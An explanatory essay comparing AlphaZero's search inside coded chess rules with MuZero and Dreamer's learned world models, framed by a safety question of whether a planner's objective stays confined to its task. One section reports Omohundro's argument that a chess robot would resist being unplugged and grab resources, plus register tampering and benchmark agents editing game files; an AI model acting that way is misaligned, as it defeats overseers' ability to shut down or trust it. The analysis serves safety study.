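# Planning inside programmed rules and planning inside a learned world model

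## Planners, models and what it means to confine an objective

A *planner* is the part of an AI system that compares possible actions by working out what would follow from each. It needs a *model*, which takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. People write some models by hand. AlphaZero, the game-playing program DeepMind announced in 2017, uses the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), as coded by programmers, to search possible moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, and the Dreamer family of agents start without such rules. They first learn to predict what follows from an action, then plan or train using those predictions.

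The choice between programmed rules and a learned world model bears on a long-standing worry in AI safety, that a machine with a harmless goal may still do harm in pursuing it, for instance by resisting attempts to switch it off. If a planner can work only with the rules of chess, its objective seems unable to extend to its power cable or anything else in the room, because the rules include none of these things. A model that a network learns from recordings doesn't offer the same reassurance, because the recordings may show the room. Even for chess, how far the reassurance is justified depends on what it means to confine an objective to the task, and the people who have argued about this have not always meant the same thing.

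### Chess as a planning problem

Chess is a convenient case because its rules are short and undisputed. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes it as a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) in which both players have full information. It is also finite, but the number of possible continuations grows so fast that the game stays hard.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and any history the rules depend on, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. The *state space* is the set of all states the model can represent. An *action* is a legal move, and a *transition* is the step from one state to the next that it causes. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things went. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning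 Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, scores a finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The *objective* is the quantity by which the planner ranks its options, which for AlphaZero is the expected final score.

A *rules engine* is a program, written by people, that implements the rules of a game. Given a state, it lists the legal actions. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state. Given a finished game, it returns the score.

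Consider a chess position with White's king on g6, White's rook on a1, Black's king on g8 and White to move. The rules engine returns nineteen legal moves, fourteen for the rook and five for the king, and the planner requests the position that follows each one. Rook to a8 is checkmate, so the engine returns a finished game and a score of +1. The other eighteen moves leave the game unfinished, and the planner must either search further or use a trained network's estimate of the eventual result. A planner that looks only one move ahead therefore ranks rook to a8 first. The planner never receives any information about the computer, the room or the person on the other side of the board.

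Machado, in slides for a 2026 university course on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The slides define planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Under these definitions, an agent can plan with a rules engine or with a *learned world model*, which is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the next state and reward from a state and an action.

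The planner can stay much the same when a learned model replaces programmed rules, but the state space comes from a different source. Suppose engineers train a network on video of a chess table in a club where the lights go out at ten every night. The network predicts the next frame better if it tracks the time, so the lights may become part of its state even though no one chose to include them. A programmer who writes the rules of chess chooses what the state includes, so the lights are left out unless someone adds them.

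### The chess robot that resists switch-off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* in 2007 and presented it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens by arguing that a chess-playing robot will be dangerous without special precautions, because it will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

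He set out the reasoning more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Suppose the robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and that the function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. A rational system then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). The robot wins no games once it is unplugged. If it would win 100 games when left running, and there is a one-half chance that someone will unplug it before the first game, leaving the plug alone is worth 50 games. If guarding the plug prevents this but takes effort equivalent to 5 games, guarding it is worth 95. The same calculation gives the robot reason to acquire more computing power, and even money for chess books and tutors. Injuring a bystander does not lower a plan's rank, because the function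 subtracts nothing for it.

The argument assumes that machines will maximise expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the Memphis presentation, Omohundro supports this assumption with a point from economics, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. He argues that systems that can modify themselves will find and remove such faults. He applies this to every architecture, including neural networks and theorem provers, and expects a capable machine to treat any barrier its operators put around it as a problem to solve. He does allow that the drives can be prevented, since the paper's abstract describes them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

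In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the case for self-protection to a single if-then sentence about chess and being turned off, which he says his nine-year-old nephew can explain to friends. He also listed critics' objections that economics does not describe intelligence, that he was anthropomorphising, and that the argument holds only for evolved creatures.

The philosopher and logician Jan Broersen made a different objection in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of his research project, Responsible Intelligent Systems. He says he searched online for anyone who had raised this objection before him and found no one. He first doubts that existing programs have goals in the sense that people do, because the programmers define the search space and how to go through it, and the goals belong to them. But he is willing to set this doubt aside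 and adopt the "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because the description is useful.

Broersen's main point still holds despite the concession. He argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space on which its makers defined it. More computing power lets the program search more of that space, but pursuing the goal by a route outside it is, he says, "impossible by definition". He anticipates the objection that the search space could be extended to cover tactics off the board, and replies that this begs the question. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, he argues, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

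Omohundro and Broersen are largely describing different machines. *Logical game*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates "logical" chess from real-world chess. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they look away. A bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares throughout a logical game, however skilled the players are, but on a real table someone can put it anywhere. *Rich domain*, a companion entry, defines a domain as rich partly to the extent that its known mechanics do not let us rule out events in this way. Its list of examples, ordered from narrow to rich, ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go.

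Omohundro's talk defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by "taking actions in the world", so his chess robot acts in the physical world from the start. Broersen's program acts only on the logical board. Each conclusion more or less follows from its premise, but the two disagree about what happens as a system grows stronger. For Omohundro, that growth includes the machine rewriting its own software, which is already an action outside chess and is not available to Broersen's program.

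AlphaZero's search is close to logical chess. The agents in *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, play real-world chess, because they have to win games while having access to tools that can open and edit the game's files.

Broersen's "by definition" is still too quick. The definition covers the goal as the designers wrote it, but the program that runs is a physical process on a machine with limited memory, and its code may contain mistakes. Whether it behaves as defined has to be checked. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make that register as large as possible, adding to the register directly works better than playing chess. His remedy is to state the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. That solves the register problem, but whether the robot stays plugged in can then matter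 to its goal. A third option is to define the objective on the states of an abstract game, which seems to avoid both problems, provided that the running program follows that definition.

### A test for confinement

Confinement is the property that facts outside the task's state cannot change how a planner ranks its options. One can put it as a test. Take a planner and hold four things fixed:

- the task state, such as the chess position;
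- the network's weights, the numbers that training has set;
- the search budget, the amount of looking ahead;
- the random seed, the number from which a program derives all its "random" choices.

The program also stays fixed, because it is under test. If no change to anything else in the world alters the ranking, the objective is confined.

Let R be the ranking, *s* the state, θ the weights, *n* the budget, *k* the seed and *w* everything else. The objective is confined when R(*s*, θ, *n*, *k*, *w*) = R(*s*, θ, *n*, *k*, *w*′) for every pair of worlds *w* and *w*′.

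Suppose the rook position comes up in two cases. In one, the operator plans to leave the computer on all week, and in the other she has her hand on the plug. Omohundro's robot, which has a model of the room and a way to act in it, would rank its options differently in the two cases. The one-move planner returns rook to a8 in both, because nothing it consults, including the rules engine, takes the operator's actions as input.

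For the test, the budget has to be a count of positions, because a budget in seconds would make the ranking depend on the machine's speed. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, each side had one minute per move. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million a minute. On a computer half as fast, it would search half as many in the same time and might choose a different move, since their measurements show that playing strength varies with thinking time.

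Such a dependence is a failure of confinement but nothing like a drive. A program that plays worse on a slow computer is not trying to get a faster one. Failing the test shows that some outside fact affects the planner's choices. Further work is needed to find out whether those choices also influence that fact in any consistent direction.

Noninterference is a similar, older idea in computer security that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). In the research institute SRI's definition, one security domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later receives. The idea is usually applied to secrecy, where a user without clearance should get the same responses from a shared machine whether or not someone with clearance is using it. Confinement has the same structure, with the rest of the world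 in place of the cleared user and the ranking in place of the responses the uncleared user gets.

The comparison also shows why confinement is awkward to check. *Safety properties*, in the vocabulary of *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, say that a system will never perform some particular bad behaviour, but security properties such as noninterference cannot be expressed by forbidding particular behaviours. An ordinary chess move can be evidence of a leak if the planner would have chosen another move with the operator's hand somewhere else. Checking confinement therefore requires comparing runs. One mismatched pair is enough to refute it, but proving it requires reasoning about the code and the machine that runs it, however many pairs match.

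### Four things that might be confined

The test as stated covers the search's ranking. When people ask whether an AI system's objective stays on its task, they may mean what the search ranks, what the network has learned to pursue, what the training process selects for, or what the output does once somebody uses it. The answer may be different for each.

A search can pass the test even if its network has acquired an odd preference, because the test holds the weights fixed and so doesn't examine what they encode. In the rook position, several of the other eighteen moves also win in the end, and the rules give a win in ten moves the same score as a win in one. Once the search is deep enough to find these wins, the score no longer separates the moves, and the network's preferences can decide between them. A network that favoured long games would prolong this one. It would do so equally in every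 world, whether or not the operator was about to unplug the machine, so the test would find nothing wrong.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, considers it a misconception to infer that the network's goal must be to win because training rewarded winning. He argues that reward adjusts a network's internal machinery without giving it a goal, so what the trained network pursues is a separate empirical question. If he is right, a reward defined purely in terms of chess is weak evidence about the network's goal. The reward still limits what the network has had to learn from, which is a reason to expect that AlphaZero's leanings, whatever they are, concern chess positions.

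The test also applies to training. One can fix the rules, starting weights, number of games and seeds, vary everything else, and compare the resulting weights. A large run probably can't be expected to produce an exact match. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks, and small timing differences between so many machines could change which games reach the learner first. It is more useful to check whether any outside fact consistently biases training in one direction. If a fault in the scoring code gave the win to whichever side made the other run out of memory, training would favour networks that did this, yet each of those networks, with its weights frozen, might still pass the test on its search.

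A planner with a confined objective still affects the real world, most plainly through its output. Somebody may read a chess move on a screen and play it for prize money, or use it to cheat in a tournament. Confining the ranking stops the planner from favouring a move *because of* these effects, but it does not limit the effects themselves and was never meant to. The difference hardly matters in chess, where the worst result of a strong move is usually that someone loses a game. It matters a great deal when the output is a design that somebody will build, since the planner may have ranked that design on a score with no term for what happens afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues more generally that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly once systems leave artificial settings such as the simulated chessboard.

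## How AlphaZero searches inside programmed rules

In the rook ending, looking one move ahead was enough because the rules engine reports checkmate as soon as the rook reaches a8. In most chess positions, no move ends the game, so a planner has to judge positions whose result is still open. AlphaZero does this with a rules engine, a neural network and *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions, which valued a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead, according to *alpha zero*, a documentation page for OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms.

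*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed paper on AlphaZero, came with pseudocode, a simplified listing of the program. The GitHub user erenon reposted it in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), and readers can use it to follow a single move line by line.

### Turning the position into numbers

The program first encodes the position for the network. For chess, Silver and colleagues describe a stack of 119 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid with one cell per square. The planes hold:

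- the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, with six planes per position for the player's own kinds of piece and six for the opponent's (96 planes);
- the number of times each of those eight positions has occurred (16 planes);
- the colour of the player to move (1 plane);
- the number of moves played so far (1 plane);
- the castling rights of both players on each side of the board (4 planes);
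- the number of moves without progress, meaning a capture or a pawn move, which decides when the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw (1 plane).

The planes are the network's only input, and they leave out the clock, the opponent's identity and everything about the computer. They also leave out the right to capture a pawn *en passant* just after it has advanced two squares, though the previous position shows whether the pawn made that move.

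The network computes two outputs from these 7,616 numbers. The *policy* p gives a probability to each of 4,672 coded moves, each combining a piece's starting square with one of 73 ways of moving it. The *value* v, between −1 and +1, estimates the final score for the player to move. The programmers designed the input and output codes from the rules of chess, so the rules shape the system before any search begins. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the algorithm would suit any deterministic two-player board game, apart from these codes and the generation of moves during the search.

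### One simulation

AlphaZero searches by running repeated *simulations*, 800 for each move it plays during training. It stores the results in a tree whose root is the current board position and whose branches are moves leading to further positions. For every move in the tree, it stores three numbers: the prior probability P from the network's policy, the number N of simulations that have passed through the move, and the mean value Q that those simulations returned.

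Before the first simulation, the network evaluates the root and the rules engine lists the legal moves there. The program discards the probabilities of all other moves and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the rook ending, 19 of the 4,672 codes remain.

Each simulation then starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and c sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high prior but few visits, and it shrinks as N grows.

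Suppose c is 1.25 and the search has made 64 visits, so √(ΣN) is 8. Move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and N = 60, so its score is 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 8/61, or about 0.20. Move B has Q = 0.05, P = 0.4 and N = 4, so its score is 0.05 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 8/5, or 0.85. The search explores B next, even though A has the better average, because B has had only four visits despite its prior of 0.4. If every further visit to B also returned 0.05, B would get the next 24 simulations before A had the higher score.

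AlphaZero's actual c grows slowly with the number of visits. MuZero's search uses the same rule, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula as c = 1.25 + log((ΣN + 19,653) / 19,652). c is therefore 1.29 after 800 visits and about 6.8 after the roughly five million visits of a one-minute search. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a set of lecture slides from ÚFAL at Charles University in Prague, criticizes the AlphaZero papers because none explains this change to the older formula or backs the constants with experiments. So how the search divides its visits among moves depends partly on the designers' choices, not only on the rules of chess.

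Once the program has selected a move, it gets the resulting position from the rules engine and repeats the calculation there, continuing down the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. It adds this position to the tree. The network supplies a value for the position and priors for its legal moves, each of which starts with N = 0 and Q = 0. If the game is over in the new position, the program ignores the network's estimate and takes the score from the rules engine. Both DeepMind papers describe this check, but the pseudocode leaves it out of the search loop, so a search copied literally from the pseudocode would use the network's estimate even for checkmate positions.

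The last step, *backup*, carries the value back along the path to the root. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search, the program adds 1 to N for each move on the path, adds the value to a running total W, and sets Q to W/N. A gain for one player is a loss for the other, so the sign of the value alternates from one level to the next. If the simulation through move B returns 0.30, B's total rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and its average over five visits becomes 0.10.

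The search therefore calls the rules engine to get the legal moves, the next position and the result of a finished game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list the same three uses when they compare AlphaZero with MuZero. Only the result measures the objective directly. The network's value is a forecast of that result, and in most positions the search must rely on the forecast alone.

The rook ending shows how much can depend on the network. Suppose the network gives rook to a8, which is checkmate, a prior of only 0.02, and the other eighteen moves average 0.9 because they all keep a won position. After 800 simulations, the untried checkmate still scores only about 0.7, so the search never tries it and White plays another winning move. The engine would have returned +1 for the mate if the search had reached it. A well-trained network would hardly rate mate in one so low, but one early in training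 might.

During training, the program counters this by mixing noise into the priors at the root. Each prior becomes three-quarters of the network's figure plus a quarter of a random number. If the random number for rook to a8 were 0.2, the prior would rise to 0.065 and the search would reach the mate after about 150 simulations.

### Choosing by visit counts

When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move by its visit count N rather than its average value Q. A few lucky visits can give a move a high average, but a high count usually means the move's score held up as the search looked further. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the probability of playing move *a* as N(*a*)^(1/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all moves, where τ is the temperature setting.

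Suppose three moves have 500, 200 and 100 visits. With τ = 1, their probabilities are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. With τ = 0.5, they are about 83%, 13% and 3%. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 100%. In the pseudocode, AlphaZero draws its moves at random from the visit counts for the first 30 half-moves of a game (a half-move is one player's turn), which gives training more varied positions. After that, it plays the most visited move.

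Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies AlphaZero's search as decision-time planning, which means planning from the current position when choosing a move. The alternative is to plan in advance and store the results in a policy. AlphaZero also does some of this during training, since its network learns from the searches.

### Self-play and the training loss

The network starts with random weights, so its first priors and values are worthless, and the only real information comes from the results of finished games. The program plays both sides of each game and runs a search for every move. At the end the rules engine scores the final position. The program labels every earlier position with that score, z, as seen by the player to move, and stores it with the search's move probabilities, π. The training process draws batches of 4,096 positions from the latest million games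 and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) log p(*a*) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the value was 0.4 in a game that the player went on to win, it adds 0.36. The second term penalises a policy that differs from the search. With search probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 and a policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it comes to 0.935, and it would fall to 0.900 if the two matched exactly. The third keeps the weights small, which helps to prevent the network from fitting accidents in the data. (The papers write c for λ, but this constant has nothing to do with the c in the selection rule.)

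The loop improves play because a search concentrates its visits on the moves with the best values, so π is usually a better guide than the raw policy p. When training moves p towards π, the next search starts from better priors. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that the new games are then slightly better than those already stored. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps on 44 million games in nine hours. In the matches published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and won 61% of its Go games against its predecessor AlphaGo Zero.

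The loss refers to chess only through z and π, and both depend on the rules engine, so changing the engine changes what the system learns to aim for. In the DeepMind study *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered rule sets with the same settings each time. One variant made stalemate a win and another banned castling. In "torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 54.0% in games at one minute per move, against 50.8% in ordinary chess. Styles of play also differed markedly.

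Even the ordinary chess that AlphaZero trained on differed slightly from the official game. Silver and colleagues cut off very long games and scored them as draws, a rule that chess doesn't have. The pseudocode sets the limit at 512 half-moves.

### Applying the confinement test

In the pseudocode, `run_mcts` chooses a move and takes three arguments. `config` holds constants such as the number of simulations (800) and the exploration constant (1.25). `game` holds the moves played so far, which together with the rules determine the position and its history. `network` holds the weights. The function also draws random numbers from a generator that isn't passed as an argument, so its result also depends on the seed.

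Suppose a single thread runs one simulation at a time and the arithmetic always gives the same results. The starting tree, including its noise, depends only on the position, the weights and the seed. Each simulation updates the tree using only the numbers already in it and the outputs of the engine and the network for the positions it reaches. By induction, the position, the weights, the seed and the number of simulations determine the final tree, and therefore the visit counts and the final choice.

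The search passes the confinement test because its computation never uses *w*, the rest of the world. Facts about the computer, such as its free memory, its processor's temperature or whether the operator is about to unplug it, cannot affect how moves are ranked. Even ties don't depend on the machine, because the listing breaks them by choosing the move with the higher code number. A program that chose whichever entry came first in memory could give different answers on different machines.

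The argument holds only if the rules engine and the network each always return the same output for the same input and read nothing else. The pseudocode doesn't show whether the engine does this, because it leaves the functions for the legal moves, the end of the game and the score for the programmer to fill in. Confirming it for a particular chess program requires reading the code that fills them in.

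AlphaZero's published behaviour fits the argument. Tomašev and colleagues call the system "approximately deterministic" for a given search depth and number of simulations, and they had to pick the first 20 half-moves of each game at random to get varied games. Silver and colleagues (2018) similarly randomised AlphaZero's openings slightly to avoid duplicate games against a version of Stockfish that followed a fixed opening book, and AlphaZero lost more games as a result. This is only weak evidence for confinement because the researchers weren't varying the outside world to see whether the moves changed, so the case rests mainly on the structure of the code.

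### Outside the function

The function takes the network's weights as given, but those weights depend on how training ran. In the pseudocode, the game-playing and training processes exchange only finished games and new weights. These contain no description of the hardware, but the hardware can still affect training through timing. According to OpenSpiel, running too many game-playing processes for the available machines makes each game take longer, so more of the training data comes from outdated weights. Two computers could therefore train different networks that choose different moves in the same position. Performance was similar in all the independent training runs in the 2018 paper, which suggests that such differences have little effect on playing strength.

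A system like AlphaZero can also play well despite failures in its policy and value networks, because the search hides them. Grupen's 2023 Cornell dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, identifies such failures. One can't detect them with the confinement argument, which holds the weights fixed.

Real runs also depart from the ideal one. AlphaZero played its matches against the clock, so the machine's speed could affect its moves. Tomašev and colleagues write "approximately," which allows for small departures, but they don't say what causes them.

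The function also doesn't cover what people do with its output. AlphaZero's search ranked moves in no-castling chess only by their expected results on the board. Kramnik publicly championed this variant, one of several in his study with DeepMind. In December 2019 Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match under its rules, at the London Chess Classic. A tournament followed in Chennai in January 2020, and 89% of its games had a winner.

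## How MuZero and Dreamer learn a model and plan inside it

AlphaZero's search relies throughout on its rules engine. In robotics and industrial control, there is often no perfect simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues give that as a reason for building MuZero, which learns a substitute for the engine from recorded play. Dreamer also learns its model. MuZero's network is trained only to predict quantities that the search uses, while Dreamer's is also trained to reproduce the images the agent received. This difference affects which facts about the surroundings end up in the state, and therefore what a planner's ranking can depend on.

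### MuZero's hidden state

MuZero trains three neural networks together. The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a *hidden state* s⁰, a block of numbers. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p and a value v, the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network.

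s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscript counts imagined steps, so s² is the hidden state after two actions that the program has considered but not taken.

For Atari video games, h takes the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, about 1.18 million numbers, and reduces them to 9,216. For chess, it takes the last 100 board positions, whereas AlphaZero's network takes eight. MuZero needs the longer history because its network has to predict draws that AlphaZero's game engine detects during search, and the fifty-move rule depends on the previous 100 half-moves.

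Schrittwieser and colleagues don't require the hidden state to match the true state of the game, or even to hold enough information to redraw the screen, so no number in it has to stand for a piece or a square.

Training uses records of MuZero's own games. For each turn, the program stores the observation, the action, the reward u from the environment and the visit probabilities π from the search. To compute the loss, it picks a position from a stored game and reads off the five actions that followed. Then h encodes the position, g runs once for each of the five actions, and f produces a policy and a value for every hidden state along the way. The program compares all these outputs with the record:

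l = Σₖ [ lᵣ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵥ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lₚ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

Here k runs from 0 to 5, and the terms measure errors in the reward, the value and the policy. The loss also includes a penalty on large weights, as in AlphaZero.

In board games, the value target z is the final result. An Atari game can last 108,000 frames, so there z is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's estimate of all later rewards, with a discount of 0.997 per step. For example, if the agent scores 10 points on the next step and 10 more on the fourth, and the search at the tenth step estimates that 200 points are still to come, then z = 10 + 0.997³ × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 200, or about 214.

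The loss does not compare hidden states with the real situation. Training changes g only because a poor hidden state, such as s³, leads to wrong rewards, values and policies later in the sequence. For chess, Go and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues also drop the reward term, because no points arrive before the game ends. In those games, the search can forecast success only from the predicted value.

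### Searching without a rules engine

MuZero's search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The main change is that MuZero calls its learned dynamics function g where AlphaZero calls the rules engine.

Suppose a simulation in an Atari game tries two actions in a row. The dynamics function predicts rewards of 10 and 0 for them, and the prediction function values the resulting state at 200. The estimated return from the root is then 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 200, or about 209. The designers set the discount, 0.997, and networks predict the rewards and the value. Atari scores have no fixed range, so the program uses the smallest and largest returns in the tree to rescale returns to between 0 and 1.

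Without the game engine, MuZero loses two kinds of exact information inside the tree. The first is which moves are legal. AlphaZero removes illegal moves from the policy at every position it reaches, but MuZero removes them only at the root, where the real game provides the list of legal moves. MuZero therefore never plays an illegal move, but its search can include one further down the tree, and the result can change its evaluation of a legal move. In the rook ending of the earlier sections, it could search a line in which Black answers rook to a8 by illegally moving the king from g8 to h7, next to White's king. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

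The other drawback is that MuZero's search doesn't detect when a game has ended. AlphaZero's engine would return exactly +1 for rook to a8, which is checkmate. MuZero's network instead returns a value for the hidden state that follows the move, perhaps 0.95, and the search can continue past the mate with replies that Black can't legally make. During training, the program treats the end of a game as an absorbing state, one that no further action changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value. If the network valued the mate at 0.95 and rook to a7 at 0.97, the search would favour rook to a7, and no simulation would return a true +1 to correct it.

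Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as playing without any knowledge of the rules, which is true of its search below the root. But a program that implements the rules still has to list the legal moves at the root and determine who won each training game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. At Go, searching with its learned model also worked as well as searching with the exact rules when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari games, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that a less accurate model may be the reason. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. It beat the best earlier system, R2D2, which has no model, in 42 of those games.

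### Value equivalence

A model can leave out most of its environment and still be adequate for planning if plans have the same value in the model as in reality. This property is called *value equivalence*. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Grimm and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) summarises it.

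The definition uses the *Bellman update*. Take a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state. The k-step update for a state is the reward expected over the next k steps under that policy, plus the value v of the state reached at the end, with later amounts discounted:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ) ]

A model is value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if it yields the same update as the real environment for every pairing of a policy and a value function. An update over k steps adds the expected discounted rewards from those steps to the discounted value of the state reached at the end. As k grows without limit, that last term vanishes, and the condition depends only on the set of policies. Grimm and colleagues call this *proper* value equivalence.

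If every game at the chess club ends well before the lights go out at ten, a model that tracks the pieces and the lights predicts the same scores as a model that tracks only the pieces, so if one is value equivalent, so is the other. But if the club stops play at ten and records unfinished games as draws, a winning endgame with two minutes left may be worth 0. A model that ignores the time still values it at +1, so only a model that tracks the time can be value equivalent. Value equivalence therefore lets a model ignore anything that doesn't affect the reward, but it can require the model to track things that aren't in the rules of chess.

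Equivalence also depends on the set of policies. A model can be wrong about a queen sacrifice and still be equivalent for every policy that never plays it. But planning includes evaluating moves that the current policy doesn't play. According to He and colleagues, the largest class of models that guarantees optimal planning consists of those that are properly equivalent for all deterministic policies. They also report a later result by Grimm and colleagues that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence. A very low loss would therefore imply a nearly equivalent model, but a real training run measures the loss on the games that MuZero played.

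### The model away from familiar play

He and colleagues tested how far MuZero's model meets this standard. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured the *value prediction error*, the gap between the rewards a sequence of actions earns and the rewards the model predicts for it. If three actions earn 1 point each and the model predicts 1, 1 and 0.6, the error is 0.4, ignoring the discount.

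The model's predictions for MuZero's own policy were almost exact a step or two ahead. The error grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps unrolled in training, which was ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. So the model was not fully equivalent even for the policy that had generated its data.

The researchers then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models evaluated later, better policies very inaccurately. This limits what a search can find, because it is unlikely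 to choose a strong line of play that the model undervalues. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

To see how this affects planning, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model alone. They ran the search both with MuZero's policy as a guide and with all actions equally likely at the start. Without the policy, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far worse than with the true simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy as a guide, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never in Breakout.

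Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the policy network saves time and also keeps the search among actions where the model is accurate. They measured this directly in Cart Pole, where guided searches had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. This would also explain how MuZero's model could support such long searches at Go, where both the policy and the value network remained in place. The failures show that the model is reliable mainly near the play it was trained on. They don't show that MuZero plans badly in general, because the experiment without the value network is harsher than normal use and the three games are small.

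### How much the planning contributes

MuZero searches when it plays training games, when it computes the targets that its policy learns from, and when it acts after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses on and off separately. They used eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, a toy version of it called Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They reported scores on a scale where 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero. When search did not supply the targets, the agent computed them by looking only one step ahead.

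| Variant | Search supplies targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves at the end | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Searching after training helped a little in most tasks, and a lot only in Acrobot and Go. Deep searches were rarely necessary, and agents that looked only two steps ahead in training did reasonably well even at Sokoban and Go.

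Longer searches after training sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the normal setting, possibly because errors in the model add up along longer paths. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. With the simulator and 625 simulations, the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

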